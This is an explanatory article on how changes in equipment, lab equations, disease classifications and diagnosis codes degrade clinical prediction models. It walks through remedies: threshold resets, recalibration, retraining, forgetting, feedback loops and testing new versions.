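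The new estimates are not more accurate for everyone. Cusick and colleagues report that, in validation studies, the 2021 equation underestimated the rate for Black patients and overestimated it for others, compared with direct measurement. Not every country has adopted the equation. In *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026) write that European guidance still recommends the 2009 equation, which they use without the adjustment for race. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 would be below the cutoff in Europe and above it in the United States, so a company selling software in both places may need two sets of labels.

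Language models may also reproduce an old definition, because they learn from text written before it changed. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models often gave the race-based equations when asked how to estimate GFR.

### When the estimate is an input, a label or both

When the equation for eGFR changes, an algorithm that uses eGFR gets different inputs for the same patients, much as it would after a change of test kit. This may do little harm. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses age, sex, eGFR and the amount of protein in the urine to predict whether a patient will need dialysis or a transplant. Créon and colleagues tested it on 27,125 patients in Stockholm, using the older American equations and then a newer European set, and the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97 every time. *Evaluation of risk stratification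 for acute kidney injury*, which covered 187,139 hospital patients, reports an AUC for predicting sudden kidney injury of 0.758 with the 2009 equation and 0.756 with the 2021 one.

But the AUC can stay stable despite large changes for some patients. Créon and colleagues note that the American and European estimates typically differ by about 5 points but can differ by as much as 25. At Stanford, the 2021 equation lowered estimates by an average of 10% for patients recorded as Black and raised them by 5% for everyone else. A model fitted to the old estimates would therefore predict higher risks than before for Black patients and lower risks for the rest.

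When a model's label is an eGFR below 60, a new eGFR equation may change the correct labels even if the inputs stay the same. Cusick and colleagues applied the 2009 and 2021 equations to 69,747 measurements from patients recorded as Black. About 26% of the results were below 60 with the 2009 equation and 29% with the 2021 one, and none moved to a milder stage. A model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would therefore find only about nine in ten of the cases under the new definition. Among other patients, any results that changed stage moved to a milder one, so the same model would produce false positives.

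Both problems arise when a model uses a patient's current eGFR to predict a later one. Suppose developers train a model on records from 2019 to 2023 to identify patients whose kidneys are failing quickly, which they define as a fall in eGFR of more than 5 points in a year. If a 60-year-old Black man's creatinine stayed at 1.4, his eGFR would still appear to fall by 5.3 points when the laboratory changed its equation, and his kidneys would be labelled as failing quickly. A man of another race with the same creatinine would seem to improve. To prevent this, the developers would have to recalculate every estimate with one equation before training.

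### What the change did to referrals at Stanford

Many doctors hoped the new equation would help Black patients see a kidney specialist earlier. Cusick and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 547,194 adults who had a kidney blood test at Stanford between January 2019 and September 2023. About 5% were recorded as Black. The researchers compared quarterly rates of referrals and visits after the switch with the rates expected if the earlier trend had continued.

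Researchers found no increase in referrals or specialist visits among patients recorded as Black. The estimated referral rate for these patients was 34 per 10,000 patients per quarter with the new equation (95% confidence interval 29 to 39) and 38 without it (28 to 53). The rates of specialist visits were 188 and 189. The referral result is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 23% rise.

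The new equation changed the stage of 18% of Black patients' results, but across all patients, most changes were between the two mildest stages. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and other conditions before referring anyone. Specialists were also getting busier, and the median wait for a first visit grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023. The researchers adjusted for this, but not for everything the pandemic may have changed, and they studied only one health system.

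The Stanford results suggest that the choice of label affects how much a definition change matters. A model trained to predict which patients doctors refer might have needed little adjustment, while one trained to predict the stage of disease would have had many outdated labels. However, a model trained on referrals would learn any unfairness in whom doctors refer.

Even when the date of a change is known, the records may not divide neatly into old and new. The new equation took about nine months to reach at least 90% of use across Stanford's hospitals and clinics. To identify which equation had produced each stored estimate, the researchers recalculated it with several equations and chose the closest match. *Towards automated identification of changes in laboratory measurement of renal function* (2014) describes an algorithm for a similar problem in primary care. The algorithm finds the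 date each practice changed its method, so that researchers can make a patient's old and new results comparable.

### Relabelling old cases

A new cut-off is the easiest change to handle if the records contain the original measurements. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, give the example of heart failure, which doctors classify by ejection fraction. Older studies often used a single cut-off, such as 40% or 45%, to separate "reduced" from "preserved" ejection fraction. An international definition published in 2021 has a "mildly reduced" class from 41% to 49%. A short program can assign the new class to a patient with a recorded ejection fraction of 46%, but not to one whose record says only "preserved".

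The 2021 definition also has an "improved" class, for patients whose ejection fraction was once 40% or less and has since risen by at least 10 points to above 40%. They cannot be identified from a dataset with one scan per patient. Relabelling patients doesn't remove the measurement error in their ejection fractions, so many in the narrow "mildly reduced" class could as easily belong to the class above or below.

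#### Brain tumours that need a new test

Clinicians cannot calculate a patient's new category if it depends on a test that nobody did. Pathologists used to classify gliomas, a common group of brain tumours, mainly by their appearance under a microscope. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification relies heavily on genetic changes, including mutations in the IDH genes. Tumours with an IDH mutation no longer count as glioblastomas, the most aggressive of the main types. A tumour without one can now count as a glioblastoma even if it looks less dangerous. In *Histological and molecular glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, 45 of 63 tumours that pathologists had called astrocytomas were reclassified as glioblastomas, including 18 of the 25 grade 2 tumours, which moved straight to grade 4.

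In *Impact of an evolving classification system on diffuse glioma repositories*, Satgunaseelan, Xian and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the 2021 rules to five collections of cases. All 444 cases in the Rembrandt collection, from 2004 to 2006, needed more molecular tests, as did 64% of the 278 cases in another collection, published in 2009. In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which had extensive genetic data, 84% of cases needed at most a change of name.

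Stored tissue can fill some of the gaps. *Clinical characteristics, molecular reclassification trajectories and DNA methylation patterns* reports that 325 of 385 old cases had enough tissue to be reclassified under the 2016 rules. But Satgunaseelan and colleagues could not classify five recent tumours even after full testing. Leaving out the unclassified cases would introduce bias, because they are not a random sample. In the five collections, they were often aggressive tumours in patients under 55, so a model trained without them would learn too little about younger patients.

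Developers who use public data may not realise that the labels are out of date. *Exploring adult glioma through MRI* (Abbad Andaloussi, Maser and colleagues, 2025) found 28 public collections of glioma scans, only two of which followed the 2021 classification. Most did not state which edition of the classification they used. *Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles* provides updated diagnoses for 828 of 1,122 TCGA cases.

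#### New diagnosis codes

In October 2015, the United States replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth. The number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had an exact one-to-one match. Insurers and researchers usually group the codes into broader categories. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied how the change affected three such grouping systems, using insurance claims for more than 18 million people. In two of the systems, the prevalence of about one category in six immediately rose or fell by at least 20%.

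The number of people in one system's heart-attack category rose by 131.5% because the system had started to include a common type of heart attack that it had previously counted elsewhere. Another system had always included this type, and its heart-attack category hardly changed. A conversion table between old and new codes can therefore create a jump in cases even when a disease has not become more common, and clinicians should check how the table classifies the diseases relevant to a model.

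New codes can also make a model's inputs useless. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, rebuilt two commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the originals were not public. They trained the models on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. A neural network with the inputs used by Epic, a maker of electronic health records, had an AUC of 0.729 on other patients from those years but only 0.525, barely better than chance, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Without diagnosis codes as inputs, its AUC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. When the researchers trained and tested the network on patients from all years, the codes raised its AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

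The codes do not explain the whole decline. A simpler model with the same inputs lost about 0.08 whether or not it used the codes. The labels had also shifted, although nobody had changed the definition of sepsis. That definition depends partly on when doctors order antibiotics and laboratory samples. Staff began to take fewer samples early in a patient's stay, a change that nobody announced, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

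New codes are visible in a model's inputs, unlike a change that affects only the labels. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* found that the overall pattern of data in the same intensive care database differed before and after the switch. Countries also have their own versions of ICD-10, and *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* warns that a model trained on one version may not work directly on another. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes software components to manage such version changes but has not tested them.

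### Testing one set of cases under both definitions

Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity fell from 90% in the year before a definition became broader to 71% in the year after. The algorithm may have become less accurate, or the new definition may include milder cases that the algorithm never learned to flag. A hospital can distinguish between these explanations by labeling a sample of patients from each year under both definitions. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 patients from each year.

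| Patients | Cases found, old definition | Cases found, new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90 of 100 (90%) | 100 of 130 (77%) |
| After the change | 84 of 100 (84%) | 92 of 130 (71%) |

The new definition lowers sensitivity by 13 percentage points in both years. Sensitivity is also 6 points lower in the second year under either definition, so relabelling the cases would not fix that drop. Something other than the definition caused it, perhaps a change of scanner.

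Labelling cases under both the old and new definitions is easy when it requires only a calculation. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the 2009 and 2021 kidney equations to 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The diagnoses agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. But the 2021 equation classified slightly more people of African ancestry as having chronic kidney disease, so a hospital should look at the results for each group as well as the total. To label brain tumours both ways, a laboratory would have to do the missing molecular tests on at least a sample of cases.

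Survival figures can also mislead after a definition change. For example, three patients with lower-grade tumours might live for 8, 8 and 2 years, and two with glioblastomas for 1 year each. Average survival is 6 years in the first group and 1 year in the second. If the patient who lived for 2 years is reclassified as having a glioblastoma, the averages rise to 8 years and 1.3 years, although nobody has lived any longer. A model that predicted survival from tumour type would then seem to underestimate survival in both groups.

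Few studies have measured the accuracy of an algorithm in clinical use before and after a definition change. Cusick and colleagues measured referrals, Créon and colleagues used old records, and Yang and colleagues tested reconstructions of commercial products. It is therefore unclear how many products still rely on outdated labels, or how much harm this causes.

### Predicting outcomes instead of categories

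If categories keep changing, developers might do better to predict patient outcomes instead. Whether someone starts dialysis does not depend directly on which equation the laboratory uses to estimate kidney function, and in Stockholm the Kidney Failure Risk Equation was about equally accurate with either set of estimates. This is a good argument for models meant to forecast, but predicting outcomes has its own problems.

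Outcomes take time to observe. After five years, 4.7% of the Stockholm patients had started dialysis or received a transplant, and 30.6% had died without either. A developer who wants five-year outcomes has to use patients who were tested at least five years ago, and treatment may have changed since then. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines were available. Once most people had been vaccinated, the model would greatly overestimate their risk.

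Outcomes can also depend on clinical decisions and definitions. If the outcome is the start of dialysis, a patient with failing kidneys who refuses dialysis does not count as a case. If a new guideline advised doctors to start dialysis later, the number of cases would fall for a time even though no one's kidneys had improved. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict suicide attempts, and it uses ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes to identify those attempts. The switch between coding systems could therefore affect the outcome as well as the inputs.

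Finally, doctors sometimes need the category itself. Satgunaseelan and colleagues mention vorasidenib, a recently approved drug for low-grade gliomas with an IDH mutation. Before prescribing it, a doctor must know whether the tumour has the mutation, and could not learn this from even a perfect prediction of the patient's survival.

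## Choosing between a new threshold, recalibration and retraining

When a scanner, test kit or definition changes, the hospital and the algorithm's manufacturer have to decide how much of the algorithm to alter. The table lists their options from the smallest change to the largest. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they generally need more labelled cases and alter more patients' results.

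| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair | Data needed | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Wrong units, lost inputs, altered file formats | Real changes in patients or disease | Old cases to run again, without labels | Another algorithm may rely on the feed as it was |
| Reset the threshold | Too many or too few cases flagged | Wrong risk figures, wrong ranking | Recent scores, preferably with some labels | The threshold fits only one machine or site |
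| Adjust the intercept | Risks that are all too high or all too low | Risks that are too extreme, wrong ranking | Enough outcomes to estimate one number | The correction goes out of date |
| Adjust intercept and slope | The same, plus risks that are too extreme or too similar | Wrong ranking | Enough outcomes to estimate two numbers | Chance variation in a small sample distorts every risk |
| Fine-tune | Poor ranking of a new kind of case | Information missing from the input | Labelled cases of the new kind, and old ones for comparison | The model gets worse at old cases |
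| Retrain fully | Poor ranking in general, outdated labels | Information missing from the input | A large, current collection of labelled cases | New errors anywhere |
| Withdraw | Harm from the algorithm's errors | The need for the work it did | Evidence of harm, or too little evidence of safety | Staff must work without it, perhaps out of practice |

If an algorithm suddenly begins to miss cancers, however, the hospital should suspend it before looking for the cause.

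Some licences forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain a commercial model (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*). A hospital with such a licence can only repair its own data, change the threshold if the product allows it, ask the manufacturer for help or stop using the product.

### Repairing the input and moving the threshold

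A fault in the data can make a sound model appear to have deteriorated. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) gives the example of a model whose input comes from a field that a system update has retired. Someone then has to connect the model to the new field. A change of units can have a similar effect. A creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 micromoles per litre, so a model built for mg/dL would receive a value no living patient could have.

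Staff can test a repair without labels by running old cases through the repaired feed and checking that the scores match the stored ones. They also need to know whether anyone else has compensated for the fault. If the laboratory converts a new kit's results to the old scale and the manufacturer also adjusts the model for the new kit, the two corrections will create a new error.

A model's alerts can become less useful because a hospital starts using it on different patients, even if nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, it typically flagged 19 patients for each true case. In February 2021 that number jumped, typically to 136, because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group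 of patients. In the original group it was still about 22. Before changing the model, a hospital in this position has to make a clinical decision about whether screening 136 people to find one true case is worthwhile.

If the scores still rank patients well, a new threshold may be enough. In the invented example where an upgrade raised every woman's score by 0.7, moving the threshold from 1.645 to 2.345 would restore the original results of 48 cancers detected and 497 false alarms. In practice, nobody knows the size of the shift in advance, so the hospital has to estimate the new threshold.

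The quickest method, which needs no labels, is to set the threshold so that it flags the same share of cases as before. With 2,000 recent examinations, a programme aiming to flag 10% of women can get within about 1.3 percentage points of its target. But the method assumes that cancer is as common as before. If the programme had just started to invite older women, keeping the same share would leave some of their cancers below the threshold.

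With labelled cases, the hospital can instead choose the threshold that gives a particular specificity or sensitivity, and clinicians should set that target. Estimating sensitivity takes many more examinations than estimating specificity, because cancers are rare. The Aberdeen team ended up with one threshold for each version of the mammography software, so someone has to keep every threshold matched to the right machine.

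### Recalibrating the risks

A new threshold changes who is flagged but leaves the risk figures as they were. That is enough for software that reports only "positive" or "negative". If doctors use the risks themselves, the figures need correcting, and the usual method is logistic recalibration:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the old risk, *p*′ is the new risk, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The hospital converts the old risk to log odds, multiplies by a slope *b*, adds an intercept *a*, and converts the result back to a risk. It finds *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to data from recent patients whose outcomes it knows.

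The intercept moves every risk in the same direction. If *b* is 1, adding *a* multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The slope changes how far apart the risks are. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. A slope below 1 therefore corrects a model whose predictions are too extreme, a common fault in models fitted to too few patients.

When a disease becomes rarer or more common, the hospital can calculate the new intercept directly. Suppose developers trained a model when 5% of patients had the disease, and now only 2% do. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the correction takes four steps:

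1. Convert the risk to odds: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. Divide by the old odds of disease, 5/95 or 0.0526. The result, 4.75, is the strength of the evidence in this patient's own data.
3. Multiply by the new odds of disease, 2/98 or 0.0204, which gives 0.097.
4. Convert back to a risk: 0.097/1.097 = 8.8%, or about 9%.

This is the same as setting *b* to 1 and *a* to −0.95. Multiplying the risk by two-fifths would give 8%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for high risks. It would move a patient at 80% to 32% instead of 61%.

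The calculation is valid only if the disease looks the same in the data as it did before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls this situation label shift. If a disease became rarer because a vaccine prevented the severe form, the remaining cases would be milder and the figure of 4.75 would no longer hold. A clinician has to judge whether that has happened, and should also check that the disease has really become rarer, because the recorded rate falls too when doctors test for it less often.

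Recalibration can move many patients across fixed cut-offs. *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality* describes a model that overestimated emergency patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Among 5,738 patients, recalibration increased the number in the lowest band (risk below 1%) from 235 to 2,030 and reduced the number in the top band (risk above 25%) from 477 to 169. Of the 477 patients originally in the top band, 23.9% died, which is below the band's 25% minimum. Of the 169 in that band after recalibration, 39.6% died. The model still ranked the patients in the same order, but a department that assigned beds by band would have to plan for the change in numbers.

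Adjusting *a* and *b* can't correct every distortion. In the invented kidney clinic, where each predicted risk was twice the true one, no single pair of values would turn 2%, 20% and 80% into exactly 1%, 10% and 40%. Isotonic regression could, because it fits a rising staircase instead of a straight line. According to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan data, this method can correct any distortion that leaves the scores in the right order. However, it needs more cases to fit reliably and can give patients with slightly different scores the same risk.

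### Why a wrong ranking survives recalibration

Suppose a woman with cancer has a predicted risk of 10% and a healthy woman has one of 30%. A formula that preserves the order of scores can change these to 2% and 8%, or to 40% and 70%, but the healthy woman's predicted risk will always be higher. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope preserves this order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. Correcting the order requires changing how the model uses the patient's data.

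*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested three ways of updating a model for Chinese patients that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The model's AUC was 0.694 before updating and 0.695 after adjusting either the intercept alone or both the intercept and slope. Re-estimating the weight of every risk factor raised it to 0.703, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.762, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

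The re-estimated weights also looked odd. In the original model, opening the chest raised the odds of complications (a weight of 0.497), while in the new one it lowered them (−0.917). The weight for chronic kidney disease rose tenfold, from 0.152 to 1.543. Differences in surgical practice between hospitals may explain such changes, but they are also typical of a model fitted to too few patients. A surgeon who saw the new weights could question them before anyone used the model.

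Recalibrating each group of patients separately can improve the overall ranking. If one scanner adds 0.7 to the scores of half the women in the invented screening programme, subtracting 0.7 from those scores changes how these women rank against the others, and the AUC for the whole programme rises from 0.95 back to 0.96. The order among women examined on the same scanner does not change.

### How many cases an update needs

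The number of people with the disease usually limits an update more than the total number of patients. At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, a unit that screens 10,000 women a year would need about 17,000 screens, or 20 months, to collect 100 cancers, and another two years to learn about the interval cancers. Even then, it could estimate the overall cancer rate only to within about 20% either way. A hundred cancers are enough to estimate a rough intercept but far too few to retrain an image model with millions of parameters.

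Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the original model on transplants from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

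| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Adjust the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Each quarter had about 60 deaths, or four for each parameter in the refitted model. The resulting predictions were so extreme that differences between patients' predicted risks were almost meaningless. Refitting on eight quarters of data solved this problem but did no better than adjusting only the intercept. One likely reason is that mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, and adjusting the intercept can largely correct the resulting error.

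Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found much the same with a score that identifies US students who report having attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted it to a 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys, by about a fifth in 2017. Refitting the score to 250 newly labelled students, only 19 to 27 of whom had reported an attempt, lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting the intercept gave more accurate risks than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 students, the adjusted score met their standard for close calibration at least 92% of the time.

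The score was already well calibrated for the 2021 survey, and updating it with small samples mainly added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found a similar effect in simulations. When the event rate was constant, calibration was slightly worse with every updating method than with no update. When the rate changed, the model without updates became less accurate in each period. A hospital therefore needs evidence of a problem, not just a scheduled date, before it updates a model.

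Frequent retraining can work when outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly. A hospital knows within hours or days whether it has admitted a child, whereas a lung transplant programme waits a year for its outcome. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. These figures compare retraining schedules, so they do not show whether recalibration would have been enough.

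Statisticians have developed tests to find the smallest sufficient update. The closed testing procedure of Vergouwe et al. (2017) first compares a fully refitted model with the original. If refitting brings no significant improvement, the original stays. Otherwise the procedure tests whether adjusting the intercept alone does about as well as refitting, then whether adjusting the intercept and slope does, and it accepts the first that passes. For a prostate cancer model, the procedure selected the intercept adjustment. Testing the refitted model only against the original would have led to refitting, but the refitted model's predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.86.

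Sharon Davis of Vanderbilt and her colleagues developed a related test and applied it over six years to a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the test led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The resulting predictions were better calibrated than those of the original model or of one retrained every year.

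Such tests can also fail when data are scarce. In the lung transplant study, Vergouwe's procedure selected full refitting for 5 of its 12 updates with only one quarter's data per update, and the calibration slope was 0.12. With two quarters' data per update, the slope was 0.75. Davis, Walsh and Matheny add that the tests detect statistically significant differences, which may be too small to matter to patients. Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge how large an error would change a decision.

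### Retraining and forgetting

If the ranking is wrong, someone has to change the model itself. Fine-tuning adjusts some or all of the existing parameters on new cases. Full retraining fits the whole model again, usually on old and new cases together. Ong and colleagues regard this as a difference of degree, and suggest choosing between them based more on how badly the model is failing than on what caused the failure. A definition change is a partial exception, because clinicians have to relabel the cases before retraining can help.

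Fine-tuning can make a model worse at cases it used to handle well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce errors on the training cases. If all of those cases come from a new scanner, training can alter parameters that made the model accurate on the old one.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of images from an old scanner and 70% of those from a new one, which now takes 80% of the images. Fine-tuning on the new scanner's images raises accuracy on them to 88% but lowers accuracy on the old scanner's images to 78%. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 86%.

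Ong and colleagues met the problem with software that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Its developers had trained it on healthy eyes, and it made serious errors in eyes with macular degeneration. Fine-tuning on diseased eyes produced accurate outlines in the example they show, but they leave open how to do this without losing accuracy on healthy eyes. Guan and colleagues warn that a model could lose accuracy on rare conditions or particular groups of patients in the same way, which would affect similar patients in the future.

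Developers can mix old cases into the new training data, penalise large changes to the parameters, or freeze part of the model. Mixing in old cases requires access to them, which a hospital that bought the product may not have. The other two methods need no old cases for training, but they limit how much the model can learn from the new ones. All three methods need old cases to test for forgetting. Clinicians should specify which cases must not get worse, including diseases too rare to affect average performance.

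### When the algorithm changes its own outcomes

Like the intensive-care alarm, any alert that prevents harm can look less accurate than it is, and updating the model on the results can make the model worse. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, but early treatment halves the risk, so only 20 deteriorate.

Suppose 40 in 100 patients with certain warning signs would deteriorate without early treatment, but a model's alert prompts doctors to treat them early and only 20 in 100 do. Recalibrating the model on these patients would lower their predicted risk to 20%. If the alert sounds at 30%, similar patients would no longer set it off, their doctors would not treat them early, and the number who deteriorate would return to 40 in 100. Retraining would do the same damage less visibly, because the model would learn that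 the warning signs were less dangerous than they are.

The opposite error is also possible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital's data would never show that these patients could now benefit.

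This problem mainly affects models that predict something treatment can prevent. When mammography software flags a cancer, the biopsy reveals the disease without preventing it, so the label is still correct.

Before recalibrating a model that triggers treatment, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning wards or hospitals to use the model or not, though such trials are slow and expensive. They also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. These models need either trial data or records of everything that influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, and clinicians are best placed to identify what is missing from the records.

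Another method compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the alert sounds at a predicted risk of 30%, patients at 29% and 31% have almost the same risk, so a clear difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. Such changes complicate the comparison because a patient with a 12% risk may receive treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The method also provides little information about patients far from the threshold, who may benefit more or less from the alert.

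### Testing a new version before patients depend on it

A new version should have to pass a test on a locked set of local cases not used to train the model or choose between candidate versions. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of updates that scored better on the data used to select them were no better, or were worse, on data held back from the start. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a percentage point or less on the selection data, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

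Sunaryono proposes testing each update on data that wasn't used to choose it, and accepting the update only if the gain exceeds a minimum margin after allowing for chance. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. Hospitals that follow this stricter rule will also reject some real improvements, but a hospital that keeps a working version loses little by waiting for more evidence.

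A rule that tolerates small losses can permit a large one over time. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, retrained a model that classifies kidney images from people with lupus. They accepted a new version if no measure of accuracy fell by more than 5% of its value on an unchanged test set. In five separate trials, each adding one image to more than 8,000, sensitivity fell by 2.5% to 4.4% of its starting value of about 63%, so all five versions passed. If a hospital compared each version only with the one before and lost 4.4% every time, sensitivity would fall to about 50% after five updates. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the one it first approved.

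Subgroup results can reveal losses that overall figures hide, but only if someone picks the right subgroups. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a model that gained laboratory results as a new input. Alerts went to the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share who received an alert was 72% to 80% lower in all five racial groups than with a version that had only been retrained. Among admitted patients with results, the share was higher in every group. A breakdown by race alone could have hidden the loss, because the change depended on whether anyone had ordered a blood test. Clinicians can help choose the subgroups because they know which patients tend not to have blood tests, and why.

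Adding a term for the laboratory results to the original model did not solve the problem. Patients without results stayed in the same order among themselves, but patients with results moved past them. Changes to the model helped somewhat, but changing how the alert list was drawn up closed the gap.

#### Two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms

The most informative test of a new version is to run it and the old one on the same cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions 1.7 and 2.1 of ScreenPoint's Transpara. The team, led by Marthe Larsen and Solveig Hofvind at Norway's cancer registry, used 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018, each originally read by two radiologists without the software. ScreenPoint had changed the model's design for version 2.1 and trained it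 on mammograms from more manufacturers and centres.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, counting screen-detected and interval cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms with a score of 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

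Version 2.1 ranked the examinations better overall than the older version, but it did no better on interval cancers. It gave the top score to more of the screen-detected cancers, all of which radiologists had already found, and to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Its scores therefore seem to match radiologists' decisions more often, including when those decisions are wrong. That would help a programme that uses the score to decide which mammograms get a second reader, but it may do little for one that uses the software to find cancers radiologists miss.

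Individual women's scores also changed in ways the totals don't show. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose to a score of 10, while 11 fell below 10. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. A hospital that runs two versions side by side can ask radiologists to review only the cases that the versions classify differently, which takes far less time than rereading everything.

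All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and the study could not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The MASAI trial used version 1.7, so its results are strong evidence for that version and only indirect evidence for version 2.1.

#### Silent mode and a way back

After the test on stored cases, the hospital can run the new version in silent mode, on live cases but without showing clinicians its output. This reveals faults that stored cases may not, such as missing scores, slow results or a sudden jump in the number of women flagged. A unit that screens 10,000 women a year would do about 830 examinations in a month. Those are enough to notice a recall rate like the one after the Aberdeen upgrade, but they would include only about five cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. Silent mode also can't show whether clinicians will accept the new version's correct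 flags or dismiss its false ones.

The hospital should keep the old version ready and decide in advance what would make it switch back. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* recommends such triggers for models that predict chronic disease. It also recommends accepting a new version only if the calibration slope is between 0.90 and 1.10 and the net benefit is better than the baseline. Net benefit is the benefit of true detections minus the weighted harm of false alarms, and clinicians have to choose the weight. It is safer not to change the model and the scanner at the same time, because the hospital may be unable to switch back if the old version cannot handle the new scanner.

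Users also need to know about the change. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner after an update, so that surgeons are not surprised by different predictions and can report problems. If a patient's result would differ under the new version, a clinician has to decide whether to contact that patient.

The table gives the first remedy to try for each cause, assuming that the hospital or manufacturer has the authority to make the change.

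| What has happened | First remedy | What a clinician has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An input has moved, changed units or changed format | Repair the data feed | Whether the repaired values are plausible |
| A new test kit gives different readings | Convert the new readings to the old scale | Whether the remaining differences could change treatment |
| An equipment upgrade has shifted all the scores but not the ranking | Set a new threshold for that equipment | How many false alarms one extra detection is worth |
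| The disease has become rarer or more common but looks the same | Adjust the intercept | Whether the disease has changed or only the testing |
| The predicted risks are too extreme or too similar | Adjust the intercept and slope | Which range of risks affects decisions |
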